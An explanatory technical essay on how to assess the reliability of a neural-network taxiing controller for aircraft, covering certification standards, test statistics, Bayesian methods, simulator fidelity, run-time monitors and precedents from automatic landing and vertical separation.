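Under DO-178C, the aviation industry's guidance on software, developing software to a level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate for that software", as quoted by Daniels and Tudor. A level cannot be converted into a rate, so the safety analysis has failure rates for the camera and the steering motor, but only a level for the program between them. Developing that program to Level A would not show that it fails less than once in 10⁹ hours. DO-178C also gives no guidance on models that predict software reliability from development data, because the available models did not produce results "in which confidence can be placed".

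A learned controller fits this arrangement badly because its mistakes are errors in the FAA's sense, but the best evidence about them is a rate. An applicant who offers only that rate has not addressed development assurance.

IEC 61508, by contrast, recommends statistical testing of software. An informative annex gives the failure-free history needed for each integrity level, based on the same zero-failure rule that the taxiing developer used. Many claims that a product is *proven in use* are also based on this annex.

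Daniels and Tudor think IEC 61508 is wrong about this, because a long record without failures doesn't show whether the next run will succeed. They give the example of a program that counts its own executions in a 16-bit counter and produces a wrong output when the counter overflows. It runs correctly 65,535 times and is then certain to fail. Another program mishandles 29 February. If started on 1 March 2016, it would have completed 35,040 hours without a failure by 28 February 2020 and failed the next day.

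The opposing view is that failures still form a random process, because nobody knows when the input that triggers a failure will arrive. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) also calls it unreasonable to exempt software from numerical requirements when engineers quantify the rest of the risk.

The two counterexamples are weaker than they look because the arithmetic of coverage fails in both only when the sample is unrepresentative. Testing a program only from March 2016 to February 2020 omits other dates on which it will run, and testing only its first 65,535 executions omits the rest of its working life. A better sample would have exposed the fault in each case. But Daniels and Tudor are right that such omissions are hard to spot in advance, and an authority that has to approve an aircraft before it flies has good reason to want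 more than a clean record.

### Why testing stops short of 10⁻⁹

Littlewood and Strigini want software reliability to be quantified, but they don't think testing can show that software meets the strictest required failure rates. Two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, agree in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also published in 1993.

Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 10⁻⁹ per hour takes about 3 × 10⁹ hours of testing without a failure, or some 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one-in-ten chance of experiencing a failure that occurs at this rate over 30 years, which implies about 10⁸ flying hours in total. The test would therefore take as many hours as 30 such fleets fly in their lifetimes, but the authority needs the result before the first aircraft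 enters service.

Butler and Finelli consider the usual ways to shorten testing, including running many copies of a system at once. This helps too little, because 10,000 copies of a system that fails with probability 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission would run for an average of 114 years before the first failure.

Another approach is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which removing bugs one by one had reduced a program's failure probability per input from 0.98 to 0.0008. A system that handles ten inputs a second needs a failure probability of 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input to meet the ten-hour requirement. (The same conversion applies to a vision network's error rate per image, if one bad image is enough to cause a failure.) On the fitted trend, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and the last would take about 340,000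 years to appear.

Redundancy looks more promising, but its benefit depends on whether the redundant systems fail independently. Suppose three separately written programs vote once a second, and each fails with probability 10⁻⁶ per vote. If they fail independently, the chance that at least two fail on the same vote within an hour is about 10⁻⁸. If they don't, the chance could be as high as about 10⁻². Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs, and found far more joint failures than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this can happen even when the programmers never speak to each other, because some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails, the others are more likely to fail too. A second vision network for the taxiing aircraft may well have trouble with the same shadows as the first.

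Littlewood and Strigini also put the problem in Bayesian terms. Take an observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for t₀ hours without failing. Under one common way of modelling such ignorance, the probability that it runs for another t hours is

R(t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

Setting t = t₀ gives one half. A thousand clean hours therefore justify only an even bet on the next thousand.

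Simulation has made some of this testing feasible. Butler and Finelli recognized that their argument might not apply to a system with few inputs, each quick to test, but they set such systems aside because a flight-control computer handles ten or more inputs a second. A developer who counts each taxi run as one trial has an easier task. If a computer simulates a six-minute run in 36 seconds, then 3 × 10⁹ runs take about 3,400 computer-years, or three and a half years on 1,000 computers, which is expensive but possible.

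However, the result would be about the simulator. It would apply to the aircraft only if the simulator included everything that causes excursions as often as once in 10⁹ flights, and the only direct way to check that is to taxi real aircraft as many times as the original calculation required.

### What prior evidence can add

An assessor usually has evidence besides the test, such as design reviews, proofs about parts of the software, or years of experience with an earlier version. Bayesian statistics can combine this evidence with the test results, but it normally requires a complete prior distribution over all possible failure rates, which hardly anyone can defend in detail.

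In *conservative Bayesian inference*, developed by Peter Bishop, Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and their colleagues, the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports. The method then updates every prior that fits those beliefs and reports the worst result (*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, 2025). The more the assessor can specify, the closer this worst case comes to the ordinary Bayesian answer.

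A simple version can be worked out by hand. Let V again be the true violation probability and ε the target. Before the test, the assessor believes with probability θ that V is at most g, a value stricter than ε, and commits to nothing else. Now look for the prior that makes N clean runs least reassuring. It makes the good controllers as bad as the belief allows, by placing all of θ at g. It places the remaining 1−θ just above ε, where a controller misses the target but has the best chance of passing the test. Bayes' rule then gives the lowest possible confidence that V ≤ ε:

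C = θ(1−g)ᴺ / [θ(1−g)ᴺ + (1−θ)(1−ε)ᴺ].

If the taxiing aircraft must meet the strict target of ε = 10⁻⁸ per run, and the assessor is 90% sure beforehand that V is at most 10⁻⁹, the developer needs about 83 million clean runs to raise the assessor's confidence that the controller meets the target to 95%. The zero-failure rule requires 300 million, although its 95% is a confidence level and not a belief about this controller.

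The developer's 13,809 runs would raise the assessor's confidence from a prior of 90% to 90.001%. If the prior were 50%, the method would require about 330 million runs, slightly more than the zero-failure rule requires.

Prior evidence is more useful when it supports some confidence that the system has no dangerous faults. If the assessor is 90% sure of that and the system then runs for some period without failing, the probability that it gets through another period of the same length is at least 97.4%, compared with 50% for Littlewood and Strigini's ignorant observer. For a period nine times as long, it is at least 92.9%. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes using this for "confidence bootstrapping", in which an operator deploys vehicles in stages, keeping exposure small at first and increasing it as failure-free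 operation supports predictions over longer periods.

A belief in zero faults may be reasonable for a short program proved correct, but it is hard to defend for a network that reads camera images. TaxiNet, for example, still had its weakness at the runway crossing after retraining.

The conclusion therefore depends on where the 90% comes from. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) requires the assessor to scrutinise all the evidence of the system's readiness before operational testing begins. The order matters because a developer who uses the same runs to form the prior and then update it counts them twice. Experience with an earlier version can also count as evidence if there is a case that the new version is no worse. Retraining makes that case difficult, since a network can get better at handling shadows and worse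 at something nobody tested.

A good record with a development method is weaker evidence than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that an observer who starts with no opinion of a method and sees it succeed n times out of n should expect the next success with probability (n+1)/(n+2). Ten successes out of ten give 92%, which is roughly the prior in the taxiing example. But a success means that a system achieved the required failure rate in service, and hardly any developer has ten learned controllers with enough operating hours to show that.

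## Supporting the assumptions behind the number

More runs can lower the taxiing developer's ε towards the required rate, but all of them take place in a simulator, under a mix of conditions that the developer chose. Before a certifier can apply the result to an aircraft at an airport, the developer has to support five other claims:

1. The test runs follow the operational distribution.
2. The runs are independent of each other.
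3. The simulator behaves like the aircraft and its camera, above all where failures occur.
4. The network in the aircraft is the one in the tests.
5. The system detects conditions outside its design domain, which is the range of conditions it is meant to handle.

The 13,809 clean runs are not evidence for any of these.

### Where the coverage claim sits in the argument

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) provides reusable safety-case patterns for machine-learned components and a process for producing the supporting evidence. The process has six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data management, training, verification and deployment. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the process to a pedestrian emergency braking system and reports that it produces 34 items of evidence.

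AMLAS covers only the learned component of the closed loop. Its safety requirements always concern the model's performance and robustness, according to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023). For TaxiNet, these requirements would limit the errors in its position and heading estimates. Whether the aircraft leaves the taxiway also depends on the steering rule, the tyres and the brakes. The coverage claim therefore belongs in the safety case for the taxiing system, supported by an AMLAS argument about the network.

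UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case for the whole product. It also calls for the developer to attach measurements to the claims in that case and keep taking them in service, to detect when a claim stops being true. For the taxiing aircraft, a simple measurement is the share of runs on wet tarmac.

### The mix of conditions

Suppose that 1% of the simulated runs were on a wet surface, and that 20% of runs at the real airport are. Suppose also that the controller's true failure rate over the simulated mix is exactly one in 1,000, so the developer's claim is correct. With V_w for the failure rate on wet tarmac and V_d for the rate on dry,

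0.01 V_w + 0.99 V_d = 0.001.

In the worst case the aircraft never fails on dry tarmac. Then V_d = 0 and V_w = 0.1, and the failure rate in service is

0.20 × 0.1 + 0.80 × 0 = 0.02.

That is one run in 50. At an airport with 200 runs a day, it means four excursions a day instead of one every five days. The increase is smaller if some of the failures happen on dry tarmac:

| Failure rate on wet tarmac, relative to dry | Failure rate in service | Increase |
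|---|---|---|
| the same | 0.0010 | none |
| 10 times higher | 0.0026 | 2.6 times |
| 100 times higher | 0.0105 | 10.5 times |
| all failures on wet tarmac | 0.0200 | 20 times |

The limit of 20 is the wet share in service divided by the wet share in the sample. The assessor can calculate this ratio for every condition and multiply ε by the largest one. The confidence stays the same if the failure rate within each condition is the same in the tests and in service. If the sample contains no runs in some condition, the ratio is infinite and the test gives no bound.

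A developer who learns the real mix can therefore restate the claim as one in 50 without any new runs. To claim one in 1,000 again, the developer needs 13,809 clean runs on each surface, so another 138 dry runs and 13,671 wet ones. The claim then holds for any share of wet runs, and the developer doesn't have to predict that share.

Lighting has a large effect of this kind on TaxiNet. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) split TaxiNet's test images into bright and dark sets. The network put the heading in the right class for 91.25% of the bright images and 53.87% of the dark ones. They modelled the closed loop for 40 time steps, with at least nine starts in ten on the centreline and pointing straight ahead. The worst-case probability of straying too far was 0.030 in steady bright light and 0.551 in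 steady dark. Pooling the images gave 0.307, which overstates the risk in bright light and understates it in the dark. Their model has only a few discrete positions and headings, so these are not failure rates for Boeing's aircraft, but the coarse grid is unlikely to explain an eighteenfold difference between bright and dark.

The assessor should ask for the sampling weights and for the records that justify them, such as a year of taxi movements matched to the airport's weather observations. Comparing the weights with the records reveals mismatches that would otherwise show up as excursions.

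### Independent runs

The zero-failure rule assumes independent runs. Suppose the simulator saves time by drawing the weather and light once for every 100 runs. The 13,809 runs then include only about 138 draws of the conditions. If the conditions alone decide whether a run fails, the test is equivalent to about 138 independent runs and supports ε = 0.095 instead of 0.001. If the starting position also matters, the true figure is somewhere in between.

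An assessor can look for this in the sampling code and the random seeds. Duplicate runs are an obvious sign, and near misses (say, runs that came within a metre of the edge) clustered in a few batches are a subtler one.

Images within a run are never independent, because a shadow in one frame is usually still there in the next. This matters for studies that build the closed loop from single images. Păsăreanu and colleagues replaced the camera and network with a table of how often each true position or heading leads to each estimate. Their model draws a fresh error from the table at every step, so a long string of errors in the same direction is rarer than if one shadow caused them all. They state that their analysis assumes a fixed distribution of images and independent, representative samples from it, and they leave relaxing these assumptions to future research.

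They also computed confidence intervals for the result, but could do so only for runs of up to four steps. They left out transitions that never occurred in the data, such as mistaking an aircraft far to the left of the centreline for one on the right. The network made no such mistake in 398 images, but by the zero-failure rule, that shows with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 0.75%.

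Dependence also matters when a developer joins short runs into a long one. Watson and colleagues prove that if one stretch fails with probability at most ε, then k stretches in a row fail with probability at most 1−(1−ε)ᵏ. For an hour of continuous taxiing, split into ten six-minute stretches, this gives about 0.01. The proof assumes that the bound ε holds for whatever mix of positions and headings the previous stretch ends with. The developer's runs don't show this if they all start near the centreline and some end six metres from it.

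### A simulator that is right where failures occur

Katz and colleagues checked the image generator used in their taxiing proof by finding the closest image it could produce to each training image. The check revealed that one version of the generator had learned to draw mostly the stretches of runway between the centreline dashes. A proof using that version would have given little evidence of how the controller behaves when a dash is in view.

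The version they used was much better. In its worst match, the angle of the runway's edge line was slightly off, for an aircraft near the limits of the range of positions and headings. The location of this error matters because an aircraft about to leave the runway is in such a position, and an average score over all images can hide errors there.

Akinwande and colleagues have since built a more accurate generator for the same problem. It scores 0.904 for structural similarity on images held out of training, against 0.849 for the generator in the proof, where 1 is a perfect match. Both scores compare generated images with images from a flight simulator, and Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee relates their generator to a real camera. A proof that uses such a generator shares this gap with a sampled claim.

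It is possible to write down what the developer would have to show. Let δ be the largest difference, over all possible events, between an event's probability in simulated runs and its probability in real ones. Then

real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + δ.

If δ is 0.01, a simulated bound of one in 1,000 becomes 11 in 1,000. The simulator adds no more than the claim already allows only if δ is at most 0.001, and none of the taxiing studies comes close to establishing that. In practice, the assessor can ask for photographs from a real aircraft at surveyed positions, including some near the edge, with simulated images of the same views. The most important check is whether the network gives the same estimates for both. If its errors on the photographs are larger, or are biased to one side, the simulated failure rate is probably too low, and the developer can't correct it with a simple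 factor.

Geng and colleagues need no model of the camera, because they carry measured estimation errors through the equations of motion. They tested this on a simulated car that has to climb a hill using a camera, and on a model racing car that takes a corner using a laser scanner. For each car they recorded 4,000 simulated runs, using half to set error bounds for different regions of the state space and half to test those bounds. They aimed for all errors in a run to stay within the bounds in 95% of runs. This happened in 94.7% to 96.1% of the test runs for the hill car, depending on how they divided the state space, and in 96.6% to 97.7% for the racing car. The few results just below 95% are within the sampling error for 2,000 runs.

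These tests check the error bounds but not the equations of motion, and the racing car's equations assume that its tyres never slip. On a wet track, the laser errors could all stay within bounds while the car slid out of the computed set. Geng and colleagues also blurred the hill car's images to imitate a change in conditions, but the blur was in both halves of the data. The experiment therefore shows that the method copes with images unlike those the network trained on, but not what happens when conditions change after the bounds are set.

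### The same network in the tests and in the aircraft

The published work on taxiing shows how easily different systems can share a name. Katz and colleagues' proof covers a network that takes 128 grey pixels as input and estimates position and heading as continuous values. Păsăreanu and colleagues studied a 24-layer network that takes full colour images. They sorted its estimates into five classes of position and three of heading, then connected them to a simple controller of their own. Neither result applies to the other system, and neither applies directly to software that Boeing might install.

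For a real product, the assessor asks for a cryptographic fingerprint of the network's weights, taken before the test and again from the aircraft. The fingerprint doesn't cover every difference, since the aircraft's computer may store the weights at lower precision, crop the image differently or deliver it a tenth of a second later. Replaying recorded test images through the installed system and comparing the outputs will reveal most of these differences, but delays only show up when the whole loop runs on the real hardware.

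If the developer retrains the network, the 13,809 runs are evidence about the old network. If the steering rule changes, the aircraft goes to different positions, so the mix of images changes even though the network and the airport are the same. Scarbro and Mangal (2026) call this control-based shift in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*. Conformal bounds can fail after such a change, because they require the new runs to be statistically interchangeable with the old ones. Geng and colleagues therefore collect all their data under the controller they verify. A table of error rates for each position remains valid when the steering rule changes, because it doesn't depend on how often the aircraft visits each position. A change in the camera or the weather invalidates the table because it alters the error rates themselves.

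### Conditions outside the design domain

A coverage claim for dry and wet tarmac in daylight gives no bound for fog. The developer can exclude fog from the design domain, but then something has to prevent the system from steering in fog.

Suppose that fog occurs in 1% of runs, that a detector misses it 5% of the time, and that the aircraft always leaves the taxiway if the system steers in fog. Undetected fog then adds 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005 to the failure rate, half as much again as the developer's whole claim. To show with 95% confidence that the detector misses at most 5% of foggy runs, the developer needs 59 independent foggy runs without a miss. That is a small test, but it covers only fog. Smoke, snow and a cracked lens each need their own test, and the developer can't test for conditions that nobody has thought of. Some detectors look for any image unlike the training data, as in the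 Swiss company Daedalean's work on spotting other aircraft, but a developer can still measure their miss rate only on the examples it has.

The domain also has to be stated in terms a pilot or an airport can check. The proof by Katz and colleagues covers values from −0.8 to 0.8 for each of the image generator's two extra inputs, which don't correspond to any stated range of light or weather. Akinwande and colleagues use physical quantities such as lighting as the extra inputs, so a result covers a range of conditions someone could measure.

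### A monitor and a simpler backup

The developer can also reduce how much depends on the network. A *run-time monitor* checks the system while it operates and raises an alert when something is going wrong. ASTM F3269, an aviation industry standard, describes a design in which a monitor checks a complex function, such as a neural network, and switches control to a simpler backup when the function approaches a safety limit. The developer then applies the most rigorous work to the monitor, the switch and the backup, which are simple enough for ordinary methods.

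For the taxiing aircraft, the monitor could get its position from satellite navigation, and the backup could simply brake. Suppose the monitor acts when the aircraft is 5 metres from the centreline, 3 metres short of the limit. At 5 metres a second, with half a second's delay and braking at 2 metres per second squared, the aircraft travels another 8.75 metres before stopping. On a straight path, it stops inside the limit only if its heading is within about 20 degrees of the centreline. The monitor therefore has to measure the heading as well, and act earlier when that angle is larger.

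The developer's main safety claim is now that the backup keeps the aircraft on the taxiway from every state in which the monitor might hand over control, whatever the network did before. This is a reachability claim about brakes and a few lines of logic, and an engineer may well be able to prove it for a model of the aircraft. If the monitor, switch and backup work, the network's failures cause unplanned stops rather than excursions. A network that needs the backup in one run in 1,000 would stop an aircraft every five days at the example airport, an inconvenience whose cost an airline can estimate.

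A monitor that relies on the network is weaker. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) gives a safety monitor for TaxiNet that uses the network's own estimates of position and heading. It can detect an implausible sequence of estimates but will miss an error that looks like normal taxiing. A monitor could use the network's internal values instead, but safety rules are about positions and speeds, which are hard to express in terms of those values. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) calls this an open challenge.

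Păsăreanu and colleagues tried an internal guard, which checks for patterns in TaxiNet's neurons that tend to accompany large errors. It accepted 9,125 of the 11,108 test images. The share of correct heading classes was 70% across all the images and 76% among the accepted ones. Their counts imply that the guard rejected 11% of the correct heading classes and 34% of the wrong ones, so about two-thirds of the wrong ones still reached the controller.

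When the guard rejects an image, the system takes another, and it gives up after a set number of rejections in a row. The model treats each rejection as an independent event with probability 0.179, so ten in a row have a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁸. On a real taxiway, the rejections may well not be independent, because whatever spoiled the first image could also spoil the next nine.

Scarbro and Mangal's *shield* blocks individual actions instead of handing over control. It keeps upper and lower limits on the probability that the aircraft is in each state, and allows an action only if its probability of being acceptable is high enough everywhere within those limits. In their small worked example, the probability of being in the one state where an action is safe lies between 0.538 and 0.871, so a shield that requires 0.5 allows the action and one that requires 0.6 blocks it. The limits come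 from labelled images and account for the small size of the sample, but not for weather missing from it. The four test problems included TaxiNet, and the version with a full guarantee was too slow for the largest of them.

### Multiplying two failure probabilities

Suppose that the network needs rescuing in one run in 1,000, and that tests over the whole mix of conditions show that the backup would fail in one run in 1,000. It is tempting to multiply these and claim one excursion in a million runs. The correct calculation is

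P(excursion) = P(network fails) × P(backup fails, given that the network has failed).

As with redundant programs, the second factor equals the backup's overall failure rate only if the two fail independently. Wet tarmac can make them fail together, because reflections interfere with the camera and water lengthens the braking distance. If deceleration drops from 2 to 1 metre per second squared, the aircraft needs 15 metres to stop instead of 8.75, and the backup works only for headings within about 11.5 degrees.

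Suppose both fail only on wet tarmac, which makes up 20% of runs. Each must then fail in one wet run in 200 to have an overall failure rate of one in 1,000. Even if they fail independently on wet tarmac, the probability of both failing is 0.20 × 0.005 × 0.005, or 5 × 10⁻⁶, which is five times the product of their overall failure rates. If the condition they share occurs in only 1% of runs, the same calculation gives 10⁻⁴, a hundred times the product. In the extreme case, both always fail in the same one run in 1,000, so the backup does not reduce the probability of failure.

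*ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) explains that aviation certification relies on several imperfect layers of defence. To take credit for a backup layer, the developer has to measure how often it fails when the first layer has failed. Showing with 95% confidence that the backup fails in at most one in 1,000 rescue attempts takes 2,995 attempts without a failure. Since the network needs rescuing only once in 1,000 runs, collecting that many would take about three million ordinary runs.

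The developer can test the backup faster by feeding the controller false position estimates, so that every run needs a rescue. The assessor should then check the conditions in those runs. If the network's real failures happen mostly on wet tarmac but the forced ones were mostly on dry, the test has measured the wrong probability. The developer can avoid multiplying probabilities by showing that the backup works for anything the network might do, in every condition in the design domain. That analysis has to use the braking figure for wet tarmac.

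## Statistical evidence that aviation has long accepted

Aviation authorities already rely on claims like the taxiing developer's. They approve autopilots to land airliners in fog based partly on a simulated probability of touching down in the right part of the runway. They also use a calculated collision rate to justify letting airliners pass 1,000 feet apart at cruising height, and they attached conditions in both cases.

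### Landing in fog

An automatic landing system follows a radio beam towards the runway, slows the descent just before touchdown and, on some aircraft, steers along the runway afterwards. The autopilot and the aircraft form a closed loop, and wind and errors in the beam disturb it. EASA's *CS AWO.A.ALS.106 Performance demonstration* (2022) gives an acceptable probability for each type of bad touchdown.

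| Touchdown | Average conditions | One variable at its worst |
|---|---|---|
| Before a point 60 m past the runway threshold | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| More than 823 m past the threshold | 10⁻⁶ | no limit |
| More than 914 m past the threshold | no limit | 10⁻⁵ |
| Outer wheels more than 21 m from the centreline of a 45 m runway | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Load above the structural limit | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Wing tip, engine or propeller touches the ground before the wheels | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ |

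For the average column, every variable follows its expected distribution. The variables include the aircraft's weight and flap setting, the wind, the quality of the beam and the tolerances of the equipment. For the last column, one variable stays at its most adverse value while the others vary. (If that variable is the wind, EASA adjusts the average figure according to how common such winds are.)

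The test in the last column catches a fault that an average can hide. An aircraft that lands badly only when nearly empty might meet the average limit because it seldom flies that light, but it would fail the test at that weight. A similar rule for taxiing would let the failure rate rise from one in 1,000 to one in 100 when the sun is low. To show that the controller meets this limit at the original confidence level, the developer would need 1,375 low-sun runs without a failure, but has 138.

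In the United States, the FAA's *Airworthiness Approval of Airborne Systems used for Takeoff, Precision Approach, Landing* (May 2026) sets the same limits for average conditions. It replaced older guidance, including *AC 120-28D* (1999). It also covers the roll along the runway, which is the closest precedent for the taxiing system. From touchdown until the aircraft reaches a safe taxi speed, the probability that its outer wheels stray more than 21.3 metres from the centreline must not exceed 10⁻⁶. This is effectively a probabilistic reachability claim, with an ε one thousandth of the taxiing developer's. The comparison is a little harsh on the developer, because the roll begins at landing speed, when leaving the pavement does far more damage.

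The FAA also prohibits two adjustments that would make a system look safer. An applicant can't reduce a failure probability because pilots use the system on only a few landings. For satellite-guided systems, probability limits, mostly 10⁻⁵, apply to landings with an undetected signal fault, and the applicant can't multiply the result by the small probability of such a fault.

### What 100 test landings can show

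The zero-failure rule requires three million landings without a failure to show a failure probability of at most 10⁻⁶ at 95% confidence. Applicants therefore use *Monte Carlo simulation*, which samples conditions at random, as the taxiing developer did. They check the simulator against real landings, typically about 100.

A hundred landings could not support the 10⁻⁶ figure by themselves. If sideways touchdown errors follow a normal distribution, an error with a probability of 10⁻⁶ is 4.9 standard deviations from the mean. An estimate of the standard deviation from 100 landings can easily be wrong by 14%, and if the true value is 10% larger than the estimate, errors of that size are almost nine times as likely.

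Engineers use the test landings to check the simulation. They compare the aircraft's recorded path and touchdown points with those simulated for the same conditions. They try to fly some of the tests in the strongest steady wind that the simulation covers. If they can't get that wind during testing, the FAA accepts at least four landings at 80% of that wind speed or more, which is 12 knots for a typical crosswind limit of 15 knots.

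Both authorities also limit how far a simulator can extend the test results. Air is thinner at high airports, which changes how an aircraft lands. Under EASA's rule, test landings at sea level can support approval for airports up to 5,500 feet, and tests at 5,000 feet can support approval up to 8,000. Simulation does not count toward approval for airports at 11,000 feet and above.

The input distributions come from measurements, though not always from many. One wind model that the FAA accepts is based on about 2,000 landings by British airlines around the world. With a sample that size, a wind stronger than any recorded could still occur on as many as one landing in 670, at 95% confidence. The flight manual partly compensates by limiting low-visibility landings to the winds that the analysis covered, which pilots can check against the wind the control tower reports.

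For systems in which the pilot steers by following cues on a head-up display, the FAA typically expects at least 1,000 simulated landings and 100 real ones, and applies the same touchdown limits. A thousand landings without a failure support only the claim that the failure rate is below about three in 1,000. Supporting a lower rate requires further analysis that extrapolates from the landings, for example by assuming a shape for the distribution's tail.

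### Performance and malfunction

The 10⁻⁶ limit applies to a system working as designed in variable conditions. The FAA treats malfunctions separately. A malfunction that prevents both a safe landing and a go-around must be extremely improbable, which in practice means about 10⁻⁹, unless the system detects it and warns the pilots in time. The applicant shows this through the ordinary safety analysis.

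It is unclear which limit should apply when a vision network misjudges the aircraft's position because of a shadow. Nothing has broken, so one could call the error a variation in performance and apply the 10⁻⁶ limit. But the autopilot has received false guidance without warning, which the stricter limit is meant to prevent.

The FAA's rules for satellite guidance support the stricter reading. Applicants have to simulate the largest errors that could go undetected and show that the aircraft can still land safely or go around. They can do this because the ground station checks the satellite signals, and engineers can calculate how large an error it might miss. A camera network has no comparable limit on its errors. Without an independent monitor, its largest undetected error might put the aircraft on the wrong side of the taxiway.

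### A thousand feet apart

Barometric altimeters become less accurate with height, so from 1960 aircraft above about 29,000 feet had to stay 2,000 feet apart vertically. Fuel shortages in the 1970s made it expensive to leave that airspace unused. According to *Manual on a 300 m (1 000 ft) Vertical Separation Minimum* (2012), by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), earlier attempts to halve the gap had failed mainly because nobody had a clear method for assessing the risk.

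The method that succeeded combines a *collision-risk model*, which estimates how often aircraft will collide, with a *target level of safety*, which is the highest acceptable rate. National studies in the 1980s proposed targets between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per flight hour, and an ICAO panel settled on 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ for collisions caused by errors in holding height. In March 1997, the North Atlantic became the first region to adopt the 1,000-foot vertical gap.

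Two aircraft collide only if they overlap lengthwise, sideways and vertically at the same moment. For traffic in opposite directions, ICAO assumed that each aircraft passes 2.5 others an hour at the next level. Two aircraft on the same track overlap sideways with probability 0.058 if their sideways errors have a standard deviation of 550 metres. ICAO then set the highest permitted probability of vertical overlap at 1.7 × 10⁻⁸, which gives

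2.5 × 0.058 × 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

For one aircraft slowly overtaking another on a parallel track, the Australian Airspace Monitoring Agency's *RVSM vertical safety assessment* (2026) gives a form of the Reich model:

N = E × (λₓ/dₓ) × p_y × p_z × (ẋ/2λₓ + ẏ/2λ_y + ż/2λ_z).

Here N is the expected number of collisions per hour. E measures how many other aircraft are within a distance dₓ along the track, and p_y and p_z are the probabilities of sideways and vertical overlap. The model treats each aircraft as a box with sides λₓ, λ_y and λ_z. The relative speeds ẋ, ẏ and ż in the last bracket convert the probability of overlap into a rate.

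Engineers can't measure a probability of 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ directly, so ICAO also set limits on smaller height errors, which are more common. At most two errors in 1,000 may exceed 90 metres, and at most 3.5 in a million may exceed 150 metres. These limits apply to the whole fleet, which could meet them even if a few aircraft had bad altimeters. ICAO therefore has monitoring agencies look for individual aircraft that hold their height poorly.

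Some of the model's inputs have changed since the approvals. *Aircraft ASE and RVSM Collision Risk Analyses* (Falk, 2017) compared figures for the Pacific from before the change with recent ones. Vertical overlap had become five times rarer, but the probability of sideways overlap had risen from 0.026 to 0.150, as one would expect when better navigation keeps aircraft closer to the middle of the same track. Multiplying these probabilities by the frequency of passing gives a risk only about a quarter lower than before.

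### What monitoring found

The original target left out mistakes by pilots and controllers. North Atlantic planners added a second target of 5 × 10⁻⁹ for all causes of lost vertical separation. To estimate this wider risk, a group of experts reviews each report of an aircraft at the wrong height and records how many minutes it spent there or how many levels it crossed. The monitoring agency combines these figures with traffic density.

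ICAO's *2025 Asia Pacific Consolidated Safety Report* (2026) estimates the 2025 risk in the Pacific at 5.67 × 10⁻⁹, above the target. Height-keeping equipment accounted for only 0.22 × 10⁻⁹ of this, so an approval based only on the altimeters would have missed 96% of the risk. Almost all of the other risk came from operational events, and nearly half of the 147 reported deviations were human errors in handing an aircraft from one control centre to the next.

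Counting accidents could not have revealed the excess. At the Pacific's 3.8 million flying hours a year, the estimated rate means one fatal accident in about 46 years, compared with one in 52 at the target rate. Only reports of smaller errors reveal the difference, so detecting it depends on crews and controllers filing them.

When an estimate exceeds the target, the region's planners must look for remedies. In *Elevated Risk of Mid Air Collision at Airspace Boundaries in RVSM Airspace* (2025), Malaysia's regulator CAAM urged airlines and air traffic services to work on eliminating handover errors. At the boundary between the Mumbai and Muscat control centres, reported deviations fell from 138 in 2023 to 52 in 2025, and the estimated operational risk fell from 2.79 × 10⁻⁹ to 0.04 × 10⁻⁹. ICAO lists better satellite surveillance among the measures taken.

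The estimates can also get worse without any change in the rules, and a single assessment made before approval would not show this. In the airspace that the Australian agency monitors, the estimated total risk was 0.92 × 10⁻⁹ in 2024. It rose to 2.24 × 10⁻⁹ in 2025, still below the target, according to the agency's *RVSM Risk Assessment in the Brisbane, Honiara, Melbourne, Nauru, and Port Moresby* (2026).

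### Staying on track

Sideways separation depends partly on *required navigation performance* (RNP). An aircraft approved for RNP 4 must stay within 4 nautical miles of its intended track for 95% of the flight time. The containment limit is twice that distance, and the probability of straying more than 8 nautical miles without an alert must be below 10⁻⁵ per hour.

The 95% figure alone would be weak evidence about large errors. If errors were normally distributed and just met that figure, the aircraft would be more than 8 miles off track about 0.009% of the time. But real errors include some that no normal distribution would predict. ICAO counted nine cases in the Pacific in 2025 in which a crew entered the wrong waypoint. The deviations totaled 302 nautical miles, an average of about 34 miles.

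### Collision avoidance from a table

The ACAS X system advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. It looks up its advice in a large table, which researchers have also compressed into neural networks. Engineers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory calculated the table from a probabilistic model of how two aircraft move. They assigned a high penalty to a near collision and a lower one to an unnecessary alert, then worked backwards from the moment of closest approach to find the advice with the lowest expected penalty in each state.

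Engineers tested the collision avoidance system ACAS X on simulated encounters, drawn from statistical models that they had fitted to radar recordings of real traffic. The main result of such a test is the *risk ratio*, the probability of a near collision when an aircraft has the system divided by the probability when it doesn't. In 2018 the American standards body RTCA published DO-385, a standard for ACAS X.

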